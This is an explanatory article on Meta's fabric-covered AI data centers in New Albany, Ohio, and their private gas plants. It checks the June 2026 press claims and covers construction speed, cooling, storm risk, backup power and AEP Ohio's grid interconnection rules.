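# Meta's AI data centers in tents and the gas plants that power them

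## What did Meta build, and what was reported in June 2026?

Meta keeps some of its AI servers in large fabric-covered buildings in New Albany, Ohio, near Columbus. These buildings are widely known as tents, though Meta calls them "rapid deployment structures". They are part of Prometheus, a computing cluster for Meta's AI models that also includes ordinary data center buildings and leased ones. Many of the tents get their electricity from two private gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, which the pipeline company Williams built for them. Each plant has a nameplate capacity (rated output) of 200 megawatts.

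The best-known account is *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*, published by the technology site Tom's Hardware on June 5, 2026. Its headline adds that the tents "take three months to build and use jet engines for power". The writer, Jowi Morales, counted three such data centers, finished or under construction, and named two of the locations, New Albany and Tennessee. Morales wrote that five conventional buildings in New Albany had taken two to three years. Meta then put up five tents there, each about 125,000 square feet, or a little over two American football fields. City permits showed that construction of the tents began in April 2026, and recent satellite images showed them complete. Meta had also "installed its own turbines" so that the site could run without the public grid. The article describes the jet engines as "strapped to the ground" but doesn't give their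 make or model.

Nearly all of the reporting rests on the research of one person, Michael Thomas, who had posted his findings on X the day before. Thomas founded Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power projects. Later sections check the claims about the jet engines and the three months against equipment lists, permits and dated satellite images.

### Chips, megawatts and meters

A data center is a building full of computers that do work for people somewhere else. The computers, or servers, stand in tall racks, surrounded by the cables and switches that link them, the equipment that powers them, and the machinery that cools them. The most important part for AI is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Meta's engineering blog described the GPU's advantage over an ordinary processor as orders of magnitude in September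 2025.

According to the same post, Meta wants so many of these chips working together because its researchers kept finding that using more computation in training produced better models. When large language models took off in 2022, a typical training job at Meta went from 128 GPUs to 2,000 and then 4,000 within a few weeks. The chips in such a job work in step, so one slow GPU holds up all the others and one failure can halt the whole run. They also need very fast links, which are easier to provide over short distances, so Meta wants a great deal of electricity in one small area.

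A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. In 2025 Meta was installing groups of six racks, which it calls pods, each containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The GPU racks in one pod draw about 140 kilowatts, or just under two kilowatts per chip, which is roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously. At that rate, one megawatt could run about 500 chips and 200 megawatts about 100,000, but a site needs more power than this because some is used for cooling or lost in the electrical equipment. Engineers call the power left for the computing equipment the IT power.

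Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Only two of the six racks in Meta's pod hold GPUs. The other four are cooling equipment, which the company's engineers wrote that they added "so the heat wouldn't melt the machines". Meta needed this equipment because its older buildings have no central liquid cooling.

A typical older Meta data center building can supply power in the low tens of megawatts. In late 2023 Meta built two clusters of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips each, sized to use all the power a single building could deliver. It next emptied five working data centers and turned them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s. Prometheus was planned as a one-gigawatt cluster, which would take dozens of the older buildings, far more than Meta had in Ohio.

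Data centers normally get their electricity from the public grid, the network of power stations and lines that also supplies homes and shops. Before a large new customer can connect, the utility has to study the effect of the extra load, approve it, and often build new lines or substations. This process, called interconnection, can take years. The alternative is to generate power at the site or next door to it. This is called "behind-the-meter" power because the electricity never passes through the meter that a utility uses to measure what it delivers.

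In *Bypassing the Grid*, the Cleanview study behind the June 2026 news, Thomas identified 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power, totaling about 90 gigawatts. Only about 2 gigawatts of that was running in mid-2026, including 1,498 megawatts at two sites outside Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Where the story came from

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) first described the tents on July 11, 2025, eleven months before the June 2026 reports, in *Meta Superintelligence*, a long article for the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis. Working from satellite images taken that month, they wrote that Meta had abandoned its usual designs and was putting GPU clusters worth billions of dollars into very light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules and no backup diesel generators. The tents then ran on grid power from substations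 Meta already had on the site, and they thought Meta might have to shut some work down on the hottest summer days. They also reported the two 200-megawatt gas plants with Williams and listed the machines planned for the first one, so what would drive its generators was public almost a year before the jet engine headline.

Meta's confirmation came in stages over the following days. On July 14, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Prometheus in a post and said it was "coming online in '26", according to Bloomberg News' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta will build gigawatt-size data centers* (2025). He cited SemiAnalysis's prediction that Meta would be the first AI lab with a cluster of more than a gigawatt but, as Quartz noted, did not mention the tents. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the tents to Business Insider but said they would not house the whole supercluster.

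Zuckerberg talked openly about the tents in an interview that The Information released on July 15. Fast Company's *Meta is using tents to build its giant AI data centers* quotes him explaining that he had wanted the infrastructure team to "not just take four years to build these concrete buildings", so "we're basically building these weatherproof tents" and setting up the networks and GPU clusters inside. A spokesperson told Fast Company that tents were going up in New Albany and gave the official name. Two months later, Meta wrote on its engineering blog that Prometheus would span several traditional buildings, "several weatherproof tents", and leased space nearby.

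Chris Malone, a former Meta executive who went on to run OpenAI's data center construction, said in a talk in autumn 2025 that a year earlier a plan to put very expensive GPUs in a tent "would have been kind of hard to imagine", according to The Information. There was some doubt about how long the tents would stay. *Meta is reportedly using actual tents to build data centers* (Mehta, 2025), a TechCrunch article, described them as temporary capacity while Meta finished its proper buildings, but Meta's September post listed them like any other part of the cluster.

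If tents were already going up in New Albany in July 2025, the April 2026 date in later coverage cannot be when Meta started building them there. At most, it is when Meta started on a particular group of tents.

Thomas published the post on June 4, 2026, and the firm's newsletter ran a nearly identical text as Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. Thomas had spent a month on permits, other documents and satellite images for the study of behind-the-meter power, and singled out Meta's tents as one of the stranger findings. The new material was the city permits for five tents, the images of them standing, the Tennessee site, and an update on the gas plants, which Thomas called "nearly complete". TechCrunch published an article the same day comparing the tents with the one that Tesla, another Musk company, once put up at its Fremont car factory. Tom's Hardware followed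 on June 5, as did Tech Times' *Meta Builds AI Data Centers in Tents* (2026), which cited Tom's Hardware for the three-month figure.

### What changed in the retelling

Thomas attributed the jet engines to other companies, but Tom's Hardware attributed them to Meta. Thomas described telling a reporter about "these tents and other companies powering their data centers with jet engines", and the reporter replied that it was like a scene from *Mad Max*. Tom's Hardware kept the *Mad Max* line but left out the other companies. For Meta's own supply, Thomas wrote "off-grid turbines" on X and "off-grid power plants" in the newsletter. EMSNow, a trade site, reprinted the Tom's Hardware story as *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*, with the three months and the jet engines in the subheading.

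The slip is easy to make because a gas turbine and a jet engine work on the same principle. Some data centers do use turbines built around an aircraft engine, which engineers call aeroderivative. Thomas lists them among the equipment that developers are buying because the usual power station turbines are so hard to get. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that Google is installing 930 megawatts of them at a single campus. Whether the phrase is accurate for New Albany depends on which machines Williams installed.

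Other details about the power supply also changed between articles. Thomas had written that Meta signed a ten-year deal with Williams, which would build the plants. Tom's Hardware wrote that Meta installed its own turbines, and compared them with the portable generators that xAI first used in Memphis, while noting that Meta's would be permanent. In *Meta So Desperate for Compute That It's Building "Data Centers"*, a follow-up for the news site Futurism, Wilkins wrote that Meta's own tents had "portable gas turbines". The plants were only nearly complete on June 4, so the present tense in "use jet engines for power" may have been premature, whether or not the machines were jet engines.

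The three-month figure in the headline is uncertain. Thomas wrote that Meta "started building" the five tents "between April and June of 2026", which literally gives a range of starting dates. Tom's Hardware read this as a start in April and a finish by June, which is three months if all of April, May and June count. But Thomas was writing on June 4, about nine weeks after April 1. If Thomas interpreted the permits and images correctly, the tents went up in less than three months.

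Thomas made a more cautious claim about speed, that the strategy had "helped cut the time to build compute in half". Half of the two to three years that Thomas gave for concrete buildings in New Albany is 12 to 18 months. Both that figure and the headline's three months can be right, because a tent can be finished before it contains a working computer, but a reader who saw only the headline would take three months as the time from bare ground to running servers. Wilkins made a stronger claim, that the tents had cut the deployment of chips from years to months. Sources also differ on the usual build time. Zuckerberg spoke of four years for a concrete building, while Tech Times gave 18 to 24 months as typical for the industry, so "half the time" could mean anything from nine months to two years.

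Thomas, Tom's Hardware and Tech Times all report five tents in New Albany. Wilkins reports six, while citing Thomas for their size. The difference matters little, but it suggests that some people repeating the story counted from photographs and others from the permits.

"Across the US" is Thomas's own phrase. The post on X opens with "dozens of massive tents at campuses across the US", but the rest of the text accounts for only five tents and three sites, two of them named. The newsletter version omits that opening sentence. Three sites in at least two states is a real expansion of an experiment that Meta had confirmed at a single location a year before, but it is much smaller than the headline suggests.

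### Why Meta was in a hurry

In the spring of 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of language models. Quartz reported that developers were unimpressed. Patel and colleagues thought the damage was more serious. In their account, Meta had lost its lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also described how the training of Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, had failed after a string of technical mistakes, including a change of data source partway through the run.

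Zuckerberg concluded, in their account, that Meta was short of talented people and computing power, and set about buying both. The typical offer to a star researcher was $200 million over four years. Meta kept constructing its own data centers while also renting capacity. In the second half of 2024 it had signed leases in advance for more capacity than any other company of its size, mostly in Ohio. It also used tents and gas plants to add capacity sooner than a new building or a new grid connection would allow.

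The model for this was xAI. In 2024 Musk's company set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, and brought in its own generators when the grid could not supply enough power in time. Tom's Hardware and Tech Times both say this took 19 days, but that covers only the time from the first rack's arrival to the start of training. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said the whole facility took 122 days. Even that was very fast for the industry, and Patel and colleagues wrote that it inspired Meta to choose a design that put speed ahead of everything else, including backup power. That is their interpretation of Meta's motives. In the remarks that Fast Company quotes, Zuckerberg complained about how slow concrete buildings are to build and did not mention xAI. Their interpretation is still plausible, because Meta had just watched a newcomer do in months what it expected to take years.

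A year later Meta was still catching up. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) judged in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, another SemiAnalysis article, that Muse Spark, the rebuilt team's first model, trailed two Chinese open-weight models on most benchmarks when it came out in April 2026. They were more impressed by the construction. They counted 27 Prometheus data centers on six campuses, five within six kilometers of one another and the sixth about 75 to 80 kilometers away. Part of the cluster was running in July 2026, and its planned capacity had grown from about one gigawatt to more than three. In October, after Meta had released more Muse models, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) credited the cluster's first phase with making those models possible in *Inside Prometheus*, an article on Meta's engineering blog.

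## How can a tent house AI servers?

A rapid deployment structure is a long rectangular hall with a pitched roof. According to Fast Company, it has an aluminum frame and a skin of waterproof, puncture-resistant fabric. The Information describes it as a temporary structure often used for sporting events and conventions. The city permits give an area of 125,000 square feet per tent. A newsletter, Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, gives 1.3 million square feet for seven tents, or about 186,000 each, but it cites no source, so the permit figure is the better guide.

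Meta hasn't published construction drawings, but other buildings of this kind all go up in much the same way. Novak describes the steps in *Revolutionary Tensioned-Membrane Structures*, a course for architects sponsored by the manufacturer Sprung. The frames arrive in marked pieces. Workers bolt them together, hoist them upright and fix them to a foundation or, on suitable ground, to anchors driven into the earth. They winch the outer fabric into place between the frames and stretch it tight with a ten-ton hydraulic jack. They then install wiring, ducts and insulation, followed by a second layer of fabric that forms the inside wall.

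The finished tent is a dry, empty hall. The electrical and cooling equipment comes separately, much of it in factory-built units that Patel and colleagues call prefabricated power and cooling modules. A power module is a small, pre-wired electrical room that a crane sets on a prepared base. Satellite images from January 2026 show power or cooling equipment along one side of each of five tents, according to *Meta Prometheus*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the site.

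### Which stages does a tent shorten?

The SemiAnalysis article *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates how long each stage takes for an ordinary 50-megawatt AI building in the United States. The right-hand column below gives a comparison with a tent.

| Stage | Ordinary building | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12 to 13 months | Still needs them |
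| Groundworks | 4 to 6 months | Perhaps a little shorter, since a light building needs less foundation |
| Frame, walls and roof | 2.5 to 4.5 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Electrical and mechanical work | 7 to 11 months | Shorter only if the equipment arrives prefabricated |
| Commissioning (testing everything together) | 3 to 8 months | Much the same |

American building rules give little support to the trade magazine w.media's claim that tents need far less permitting. Novak notes that a membrane structure standing for 180 days or longer comes under the International Building Code, the model code for permanent buildings. Meta's tents also needed city permits, which is how Thomas found them.

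The midpoints of the ranges for each construction stage add up to about 22 months, of which the frame, walls and roof take 3.5. Even a shell that took no time to build would save only about 16% of that, so fabric alone can't explain Thomas's claim that Meta halved its build time. Meta also used prefabricated equipment, left out the diesel generators, and built on a campus where it already had substations. The saving also looks larger because the older New Albany buildings used for comparison had taken two to three years, longer than Bontigui and colleagues' estimate for an ordinary building.

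Developers can also put up a shell quickly without fabric. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe used steel frames and factory-made metal panels, and had each building weatherproof in under eight weeks. Compass, another developer, puts up a building's frame and roof in 18 to 21 days. By comparison, three months for a group of tents is quick but not extraordinary. Sprung's showcase project also took much longer to finish than its shell did. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, waited 11 months for its finished 222,700-square-foot headquarters, according to Novak, though it had expected a conventional building to take two to three years.

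Commissioning is especially hard to speed up because a factory can test a single module, but the power supply, generators and batteries are first connected on site. Engineers start each system separately, then run them all together while simulating failures, such as a failed pump or the loss of a power feed. Bontigui and colleagues warn that some projects meet six-to-nine-month schedules partly by shortening this testing, so faults appear after the servers are running.

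### How does the heat get out?

In October 2024, Meta presented a 140-kilowatt liquid-cooled rack for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *OCP 2024 Spotlight* (2024). The two GPU racks in each of Meta's pods share that load. Measured AI describes a newer design, called Clemente, that fits all 72 GPUs into one rack.

Air alone can't easily cool equipment packed this tightly. Carrying away 140 kilowatts with a temperature rise of 15°C takes about 2.2 liters of water a second, or 7.7 cubic meters of air. The heat therefore starts its journey in liquid:

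1. Each chip sits against a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside. Liquid runs through the channels and picks up the heat.
2. Hoses carry the warm liquid out of the rack.
3. In a building without its own cooling water, the liquid flows to neighboring racks that work like car radiators. Fans blow room air across them, the air warms up, and the cooled liquid returns to the chips. The building then has to expel the warm air or cool it.
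4. In a building with cooling water, a heat exchanger passes the heat from the chips' liquid to a second loop of water without mixing the two. Pipes take that water to chillers or cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors.

Steps 3 and 4 are alternatives. Google uses step 4 at its New Albany campus, across the road from Meta's, with a heat exchanger at the end of each aisle and cooling towers outside. Meta uses the radiator racks in older halls and piped water in buildings designed for AI, according to Measured AI. Even with piped water, parts that the liquid doesn't reach still release some heat into the room.

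The shell only keeps out the rain, supports ducts and vents, and helps separate cool incoming air from hot exhaust. Its thin walls have little effect on cooling because the servers produce far more heat than sunlight adds. At noon in summer, about 12 megawatts of sunlight could fall on a roof of this size. If a tenth of that got through, it would add less than 5% to the roughly 26 megawatts of heat from the computers. Insulation would reduce it further.

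Meta's cooling method in the tents is uncertain, and Epoch AI lists the site's cooling as "Unknown". The best clue is infrared drone video from August 31, 2026, in which the roof vents of four tents glowed while those of two others did not. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the four were running. It also means that warm air leaves through the roof, as it would with radiator racks, but a water-cooled hall has to expel warm air too. The video doesn't show how much of the heat leaves this way. If air carried all the heat from a tent, about 1,400 cubic meters would have to pass through every second at the same 15°C rise.

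w.media's *The tent data centers powering the AI race* (2025) is more definite. It describes basic ventilation designed around outside air and puts the efficiency of the liquid cooling at about 95%. The article gives no source for either claim, and neither is safe to rely on.

### How much computing fits inside?

Epoch AI estimates that the four tents running in August added 103 megawatts of IT power, or about 26 megawatts each. Each tent covers 125,000 square feet, so it holds roughly 200 watts of IT power per square foot.

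The estimate fits what is known about the power supply. One 200-megawatt plant serves six tents, or about 33 megawatts per tent. If 26 of those megawatts reach the computers, cooling and other equipment add about 30% to the computers' power use. Epoch AI puts this overhead at 20% to 50% across the 99 AI data centers it tracks.

The table compares a tent with other recent buildings. The figures for Meta's New Albany halls come from Cleanview's *Meta New Albany* listings. Those for Meta's planned campus in Lebanon, Indiana, come from ConstructConnect's *$10B Meta Indiana Data Center Campus Expected to Create 4,000 Construction Jobs*.

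| Building | Power | Floor area (sq ft) | Watts per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, IT power only | 26 MW | 125,000 | about 200 |
| Tent, including cooling and losses | 33 MW | 125,000 | about 270 |
| Meta hall, New Albany, 2020 | 48 MW | 486,835 | 99 |
| Meta hall, New Albany, 2025 | 99 MW | 362,317 | 273 |
| Another Meta hall, New Albany, 2025 | 99 MW | 302,944 | 327 |
| Meta campus, Indiana, planned | 1,000 MW | 4 million | 250 |

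Meta hasn't had to spread its servers thinly to house them in tents. A tent holds two to three times as much power per square foot as Meta's 2020 hall, and about as much as its new permanent buildings or somewhat less. These comparisons hold whether or not the figures from Cleanview and ConstructConnect include cooling, which neither specifies.

The tent also has plenty of floor space, and will run out of power and cooling long before it fills up. Each of Meta's six-rack pods holds 72 GPUs and draws 140 kilowatts, so 26 megawatts would run about 185 pods, or some 13,000 GPUs. Each pod would have nearly 700 square feet, roughly ten times the area its racks cover, though some of that space has to go to aisles, network switches and electrical equipment.

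### Could a storm destroy it?

At Cleanview's figure of about $60,000 a chip, one tent could hold roughly $800 million worth of GPUs. Some readers of the June 2026 article thought this was risky in a country with tornadoes. Another reader, commenting on Tom's Hardware, replied that the buildings are "Sprung Structures" and can withstand "FE3" (presumably EF3) tornadoes.

Sprung is a plausible supplier of Meta's tents. Its *Data Centers* page advertises aluminum-framed fabric buildings up to 200 feet wide. At that width, a 125,000-square-foot hall would be 625 feet long. But Meta hasn't named its supplier, Sprung's page doesn't mention Meta, and other companies make similar buildings.

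The tornado rating is harder to accept. A Sprung building might be strong enough for an EF3 tornado, but the company's figures don't show that Meta's tents are. EF3 is the fourth of six steps on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which grades tornadoes by damage, and covers winds of 136 to 165 miles per hour, according to Northern Link's *Designing for Resilience*. Sprung doesn't publish one wind rating for all its buildings, because engineers design each one for its site. Its *Performance & Durability* page gives a design speed of 120 miles per hour for a building on Shemya, an Alaskan island, and its *Hurricane Report* (2024) lists 130 for a church in Buras, Louisiana. Both are below the EF3 range. The church survived Hurricane Ivan, and its pastor recalled a police officer's estimate that winds exceeded 100 miles per hour for two to three hours. The *Performance & Durability* page also lists 175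 miles per hour in Anguilla and 250 in Vanuatu, without specifying whether these are design speeds or storm winds.

"Hurricane-proof" is also weak evidence of how much wind the tents can withstand. Fast Company used the word, but Zuckerberg says only "weatherproof" in the quotation beneath it. The tents' structural drawings should include the design wind speed, which would be much better evidence.

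Fabric buildings have a mixed record. An engineering paper, *Load Paths in Fabric Membrane Structures Informed by Failure Analysis*, reports that several have failed in winds below the speeds they were designed for, and that engineers know little about how wind forces travel through them. To study this, the researchers fitted 66 sensors to a fabric building near Panama City, Florida, and recorded its movements through ten windstorms in 2020. Still, the US military has a standard specification for using such buildings as aircraft hangars, NAVFAC's *Frame Supported Membrane Structures for Aircraft Hangars or Protection of Aircraft* (2026), which includes requirements for wind, snow and rain.

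A tornado is unlikely to hit the tents directly, which is the best argument for using them. Tornado paths are usually less than 1,000 feet wide, according to the Whole Building Design Guide, and the most violent tornadoes are rare. A strong one could badly damage an ordinary building too. But Meta has put several tents close together, so one tornado could hit more than one of them. Strong straight-line winds from thunderstorms can also cover a much wider area than a tornado. Meta seems to be accepting a somewhat larger chance of a very expensive loss, but no one outside the company can work out how much larger without knowing the tents' design wind speed.

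### Heat, dust, fire and theft

A hot day is mainly a problem for the cooling equipment and the power supply. Sprung lists buildings in Kuwait that have been exposed to 53°C, well above anything Ohio gets, but servers in an undamaged tent can still overheat if the chillers can't keep up. Patel and colleagues warned of shutdowns on the hottest days because of limited grid electricity, and an ordinary building with the same supply would have the same problem.

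Dust could clog the radiators or settle on circuit boards, especially next to a construction site. Sprung claims that its buildings let in virtually no air through the shell. Structure magazine (2022) warns that crumbling concrete can also get into servers and cooling systems and make them overheat. Filters and cooling design matter more than the wall material. A hall that draws in outside air needs much more filtering than one that recirculates its own, so the risk depends on which of these Meta uses, and Meta hasn't disclosed that.

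For fire safety, the building code puts a noncombustible frame with an approved membrane in a class called Type IIB, as Novak explains. Many ordinary steel buildings are in the same class. Type IIB requires materials that don't burn, but it doesn't require the frame to survive a fire for any set time. Aluminum also weakens at lower temperatures than steel. Builders can hang sprinklers from the frame, and Sprung makes its membranes flame-retardant. These measures give people time to get out and may contain a small fire. They do less to protect the equipment, which water and smoke can ruin even if the building survives.

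One commenter quoted by Tom's Hardware compared the tents to an expensive racing bike with a $9 lock, which is unfair about ordinary theft but partly fair about sabotage. Meta can protect a tent with the same fences, guards, cameras and locked gates that other data centers rely on. A loaded rack also weighs more than a ton, so thieves couldn't carry one out through a hole in the wall, though individual trays of chips are easier to steal. Fabric would do little to stop a vehicle, a bullet or a small drone.

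The tents may also wear out sooner than conventional buildings. Bontigui and colleagues doubt that Meta meant them to give decades of protection, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes them as housing for equipment while permanent buildings are under construction. But Sprung calls its buildings permanent, and the code allows them to be. The chips will probably be obsolete well before the frame wears out, so a shorter life may not matter much if Meta is willing to replace the fabric or the whole building.

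### What happens when the power fails?

Most data centers have batteries that take over when the power fails and diesel generators that then carry the load until the fuel runs out. Patel and colleagues saw no diesel generators at the early tents. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes this as deliberately giving up backup for speed. Leaving the generators out meant fewer large machines to buy, install and test. The gas plants that came later have their own spare generators and batteries.

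The trade makes more sense for training than for most other computing. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers called weights. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume, such as the current position in the training data. After a power cut, the machines load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. With hourly checkpoints, an outage would erase half an hour of work on average, and more time would be lost while the power was out and the machines restarted. A few such outages a year would be annoying and expensive, but they wouldn't ruin the model.

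Interruptions waste more computing time on larger jobs. Since one failure can halt a whole run, a power cut in one tent could leave chips idle in buildings that still have electricity. Meta had already reduced its rate of interruptions by a factor of about 50, after finding that frequent failures could stop a job from making any progress. Checkpoints make occasional power cuts tolerable but can't make up for an unreliable supply.

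Serving users is different from training because someone is waiting for the answer. If a chatbot's server goes down, a saved copy of the model doesn't help the person whose question was lost. Another data center can take over, and Meta has built software for moving traffic away from a failed site, but the other site needs the right model loaded and enough spare chips. AI chips are too scarce and expensive for a company to want many of them idle. Measured AI reports that the New Albany campus also supports Instagram, WhatsApp and the Meta AI assistant. If the tents do any of that work, going without backup is riskier than it is for training alone.

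### Earlier tents

Tesla put up tents in the parking lot of its Fremont factory in 2018, when it was struggling to produce the Model 3 fast enough, according to *Meta краде тактику у Tesla та будує центри обробки даних у наметах* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's June story. Novak names Tesla among the companies using aluminum-framed fabric buildings. Tesla's tents show that a large manufacturer could run heavy equipment under fabric, but a car assembly line needs far less cooling than 13,000 GPUs.

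Two Microsoft data center designers kept racks of servers in a tent for several months in 2008 without a failure, according to w.media. The article overstates the result by calling it proof that tents are tougher than they look, and it doesn't give the number of servers or their power. Servers of that time used a small fraction of the power of Meta's racks. The trial is decent evidence that computers can tolerate a simple shelter, but we can learn almost nothing from it about cooling tens of megawatts of equipment in one.

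Cryptocurrency mines are probably a better precedent, since they pack many hot chips into cheap buildings. Sprung's *Data Centers* (2023), a brochure that predates Meta's tents, advertises an insulated mining facility with "limited foundation requirements" and construction "within weeks".

### Other ways to build quickly

Meta is unusual in using fabric, but much of the industry is now moving construction work into factories. Bontigui and colleagues count more than 61 gigawatts of capacity, at over 1,000 sites, that uses some kind of modular or prefabricated construction. A site can qualify with just factory-wired electrical equipment inside an otherwise ordinary building. The total is also about four times the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, so it doesn't measure how much AI computing runs in factory-built data centers.

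An expected shortage of electricians is one of the main reasons for using prefabricated modules beside the tents. Bontigui and colleagues expect the shortage to begin in 2027 and to be worst in places such as Texas and Ohio. They estimate that fitting out an AI hall takes about 12,000 hours of on-site work per megawatt, and that moving the electrical and mechanical work to a factory cuts this to 4,500. The fabric roof doesn't save electricians any time, because they still have to wire the same servers under it.

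Amazon has concentrated on this inside work. In its Project Houdini, factories build sections of a server hall about 45 feet long, with the wiring and other fittings already installed, and trucks deliver them to the site. This cuts the time to install a hall from as much as 15 weeks to two or three, and saves more than 50,000 hours of electricians' work per module. Amazon is aiming for about 25 weeks from the start of construction to the first server room. It is also rolling out a modular building design, codenamed SAMDC, which uses narrower, more repetitive structures arranged around the equipment.

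Other companies have kept conventional materials but simplified the building. QTS, which leases data centers to other companies, put up the steel for a 420-megawatt phase in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in about five months and delivered the buildings in about 11. Crusoe makes one-megawatt units called Spark that arrive almost complete. It started with four at a site in Nevada and later announced it would expand to 24. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is buying a complete factory-made system from the equipment maker Vertiv for a project in Corpus Christi, Texas, with 704 megawatts of leased IT power.

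Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a fully modular 50-megawatt building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, about 36% less time than building everything on site. That saving is well below the 50% to 85% that some vendors advertise for individual parts of the job. Factory construction can also cause delays. Vertiv's modular systems take more than a year to arrive, and a module that can travel through Virginia on an ordinary oversize permit may need a special engineering review in Ohio, which has lower limits. Some operators and contractors also told Bontigui and colleagues that modular equipment had proved unreliable, and sending a crew to repair it on site can use up all the time saved by building it in a factory.

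## Why did Meta not wait for the public grid?

When the application for Meta's first gas plant went to Ohio's power siting board in early 2025, the local utility, AEP Ohio, wasn't signing up new data centers. It had stopped in March 2023 to study the effect of about 30,000 megawatts of expected new demand, according to the law firm Vorys. It didn't start again until after July 2025. The early tents could run on substations Meta already had, but another 400 megawatts would probably have meant waiting for the pause to end and then for new high-voltage lines.

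### How does a large user get connected?

AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), owns the local wires and deals with customers. It began calling itself Ohio Power Company in late 2026. PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid in Ohio and much of the mid-Atlantic, and plans its expansion. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approves AEP Ohio's terms of service, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM.

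The utility's guide for applicants, AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, sets out the process for any new data center or expansion of 25 megawatts or more:

1. The developer shows that it controls a particular site, states how much power it will want and how quickly, and pays a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000.
2. AEP Ohio models the effect on the grid. It aims to do this in 45 days, or 60 if the customer needs upgrades to the regional grid. It groups customers who depend on the same upgrade, according to how much capacity the upgrade should add.
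3. The developer has 60 days to sign two contracts. One makes it repay all the construction costs if it cancels or delays by more than a year. The other covers the electricity service and includes an estimated start date.
4. AEP Ohio adds the new demand to the forecast it sends to PJM, which plans any regional upgrades.
5. Once the lines and substations are ready, AEP Ohio switches the customer on.

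The first three steps can take less than six months. Most of the wait comes afterwards, during planning and construction. In April 2026, AEP (2026) presented its plan for connecting one customer in Ohio. The plan includes a new switching station, 345-kilovolt lines from an existing station, and new circuit breakers, at a cost of $156.6 million. The existing station is less than two miles away and can handle the extra load, but the work would still take about 20 months if AEP finished by the end of 2027, as it hoped.

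Central Ohio has a harder problem, because the lines that bring in power are nearing their capacity. When lines carry too much power over a long distance, the voltage at the far end drops, and eventually equipment there stops working properly. PJM expected this to happen in central Ohio and asked companies to propose solutions, according to a letter from AEP Ohio (2025) about its load studies. The plans for the area include new 765-kilovolt lines, which can carry far more power than 345-kilovolt lines. In February 2025, AEP expected its transmission lines to take 7 to 10 years to meet the full demand, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). That would be between 2032 and 2035. Thomas gives seven years as the longest wait for a data center nationally, so central Ohio is among the slowest places.

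Even a modest grid improvement takes a couple of years. In November 2026, Google offered to pay an extra $10.8 million for better wires on 15.5 miles of aging lines in Columbus (Google, 2026). If regulators approve, the upgrade should be in service by late 2028, and Google will get 24 megawatts of already contracted power about two years early. That is slightly less than the computers in one of Meta's tents use. The new wires could eventually carry over 700 megawatts more, but only after the 765-kilovolt lines are finished.

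### The pause and the data center tariff

AEP Ohio's 28-month pause was partly a response to the difficulty of forecasting demand, since developers often apply in several places for a project they mean to build only once. A utility that plans for every application may build lines nobody uses and charge its other customers for them, while planning for too few may leave it short of capacity.

PUCO's answer, in July 2025, was a special tariff, meaning a set of prices and conditions, for large data centers. PUCO (2025) also ordered AEP Ohio to lift the pause as soon as possible. The tariff took effect on July 23 with these main terms:

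- The contract lasts up to 12 years, with up to four years for the data center to reach full size and eight more after that.
- The customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity in most cases, even if it uses less. A 200-megawatt data center would pay for at least 170 megawatts once it reached full size.
- A customer without very strong credit and plenty of cash has to put up collateral worth half of the minimum charges for the whole contract.
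- A customer can leave early only after the fifth year at full size, and has to pay three more years of minimum charges to do so.

Meta's subsidiary Sidecat joined Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others in a rival settlement in October 2024, but PUCO didn't adopt it. The technology companies had pushed for shorter contracts and more flexibility while their sites were growing, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. But Meta's ten-year agreement with Williams is nearly as long as AEP Ohio's standard contract, so a wish to avoid long commitments can't explain much of its decision to use gas, and the wait for grid power is a better explanation.

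Interest fell sharply once applicants had to commit money. AEP Ohio had counted 50 potential customers wanting 30 gigawatts, according to *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs of data centers?* (Tomich, 2026). Developers then paid for studies covering about 13 gigawatts, and by February 2026 they had signed contracts for only 5.6 gigawatts, including 4.8 in central Ohio. The utility says the tariff removed "tire kickers". *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the free-market Buckeye Institute, argues that the tariff and the pause risk driving real investment to other states.

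Both effects are possible, and we can't tell from the drop in applications how large each one was. But large developers are still coming to Ohio. In October 2026, AEP's contracted large loads across all its states rose 22% to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt Ohio data center (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*).

The queue is still long under the tariff, too. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12.2 gigawatts before the tariff took effect, and the total in February, including those contracts, was almost 18 gigawatts. The Buckeye Institute puts Ohio's current data center demand at roughly 600 megawatts. Customers who signed under the tariff can expect service by 2030, which would have been about four years too late for Meta's 2026 target.

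### Would newer rules have helped?

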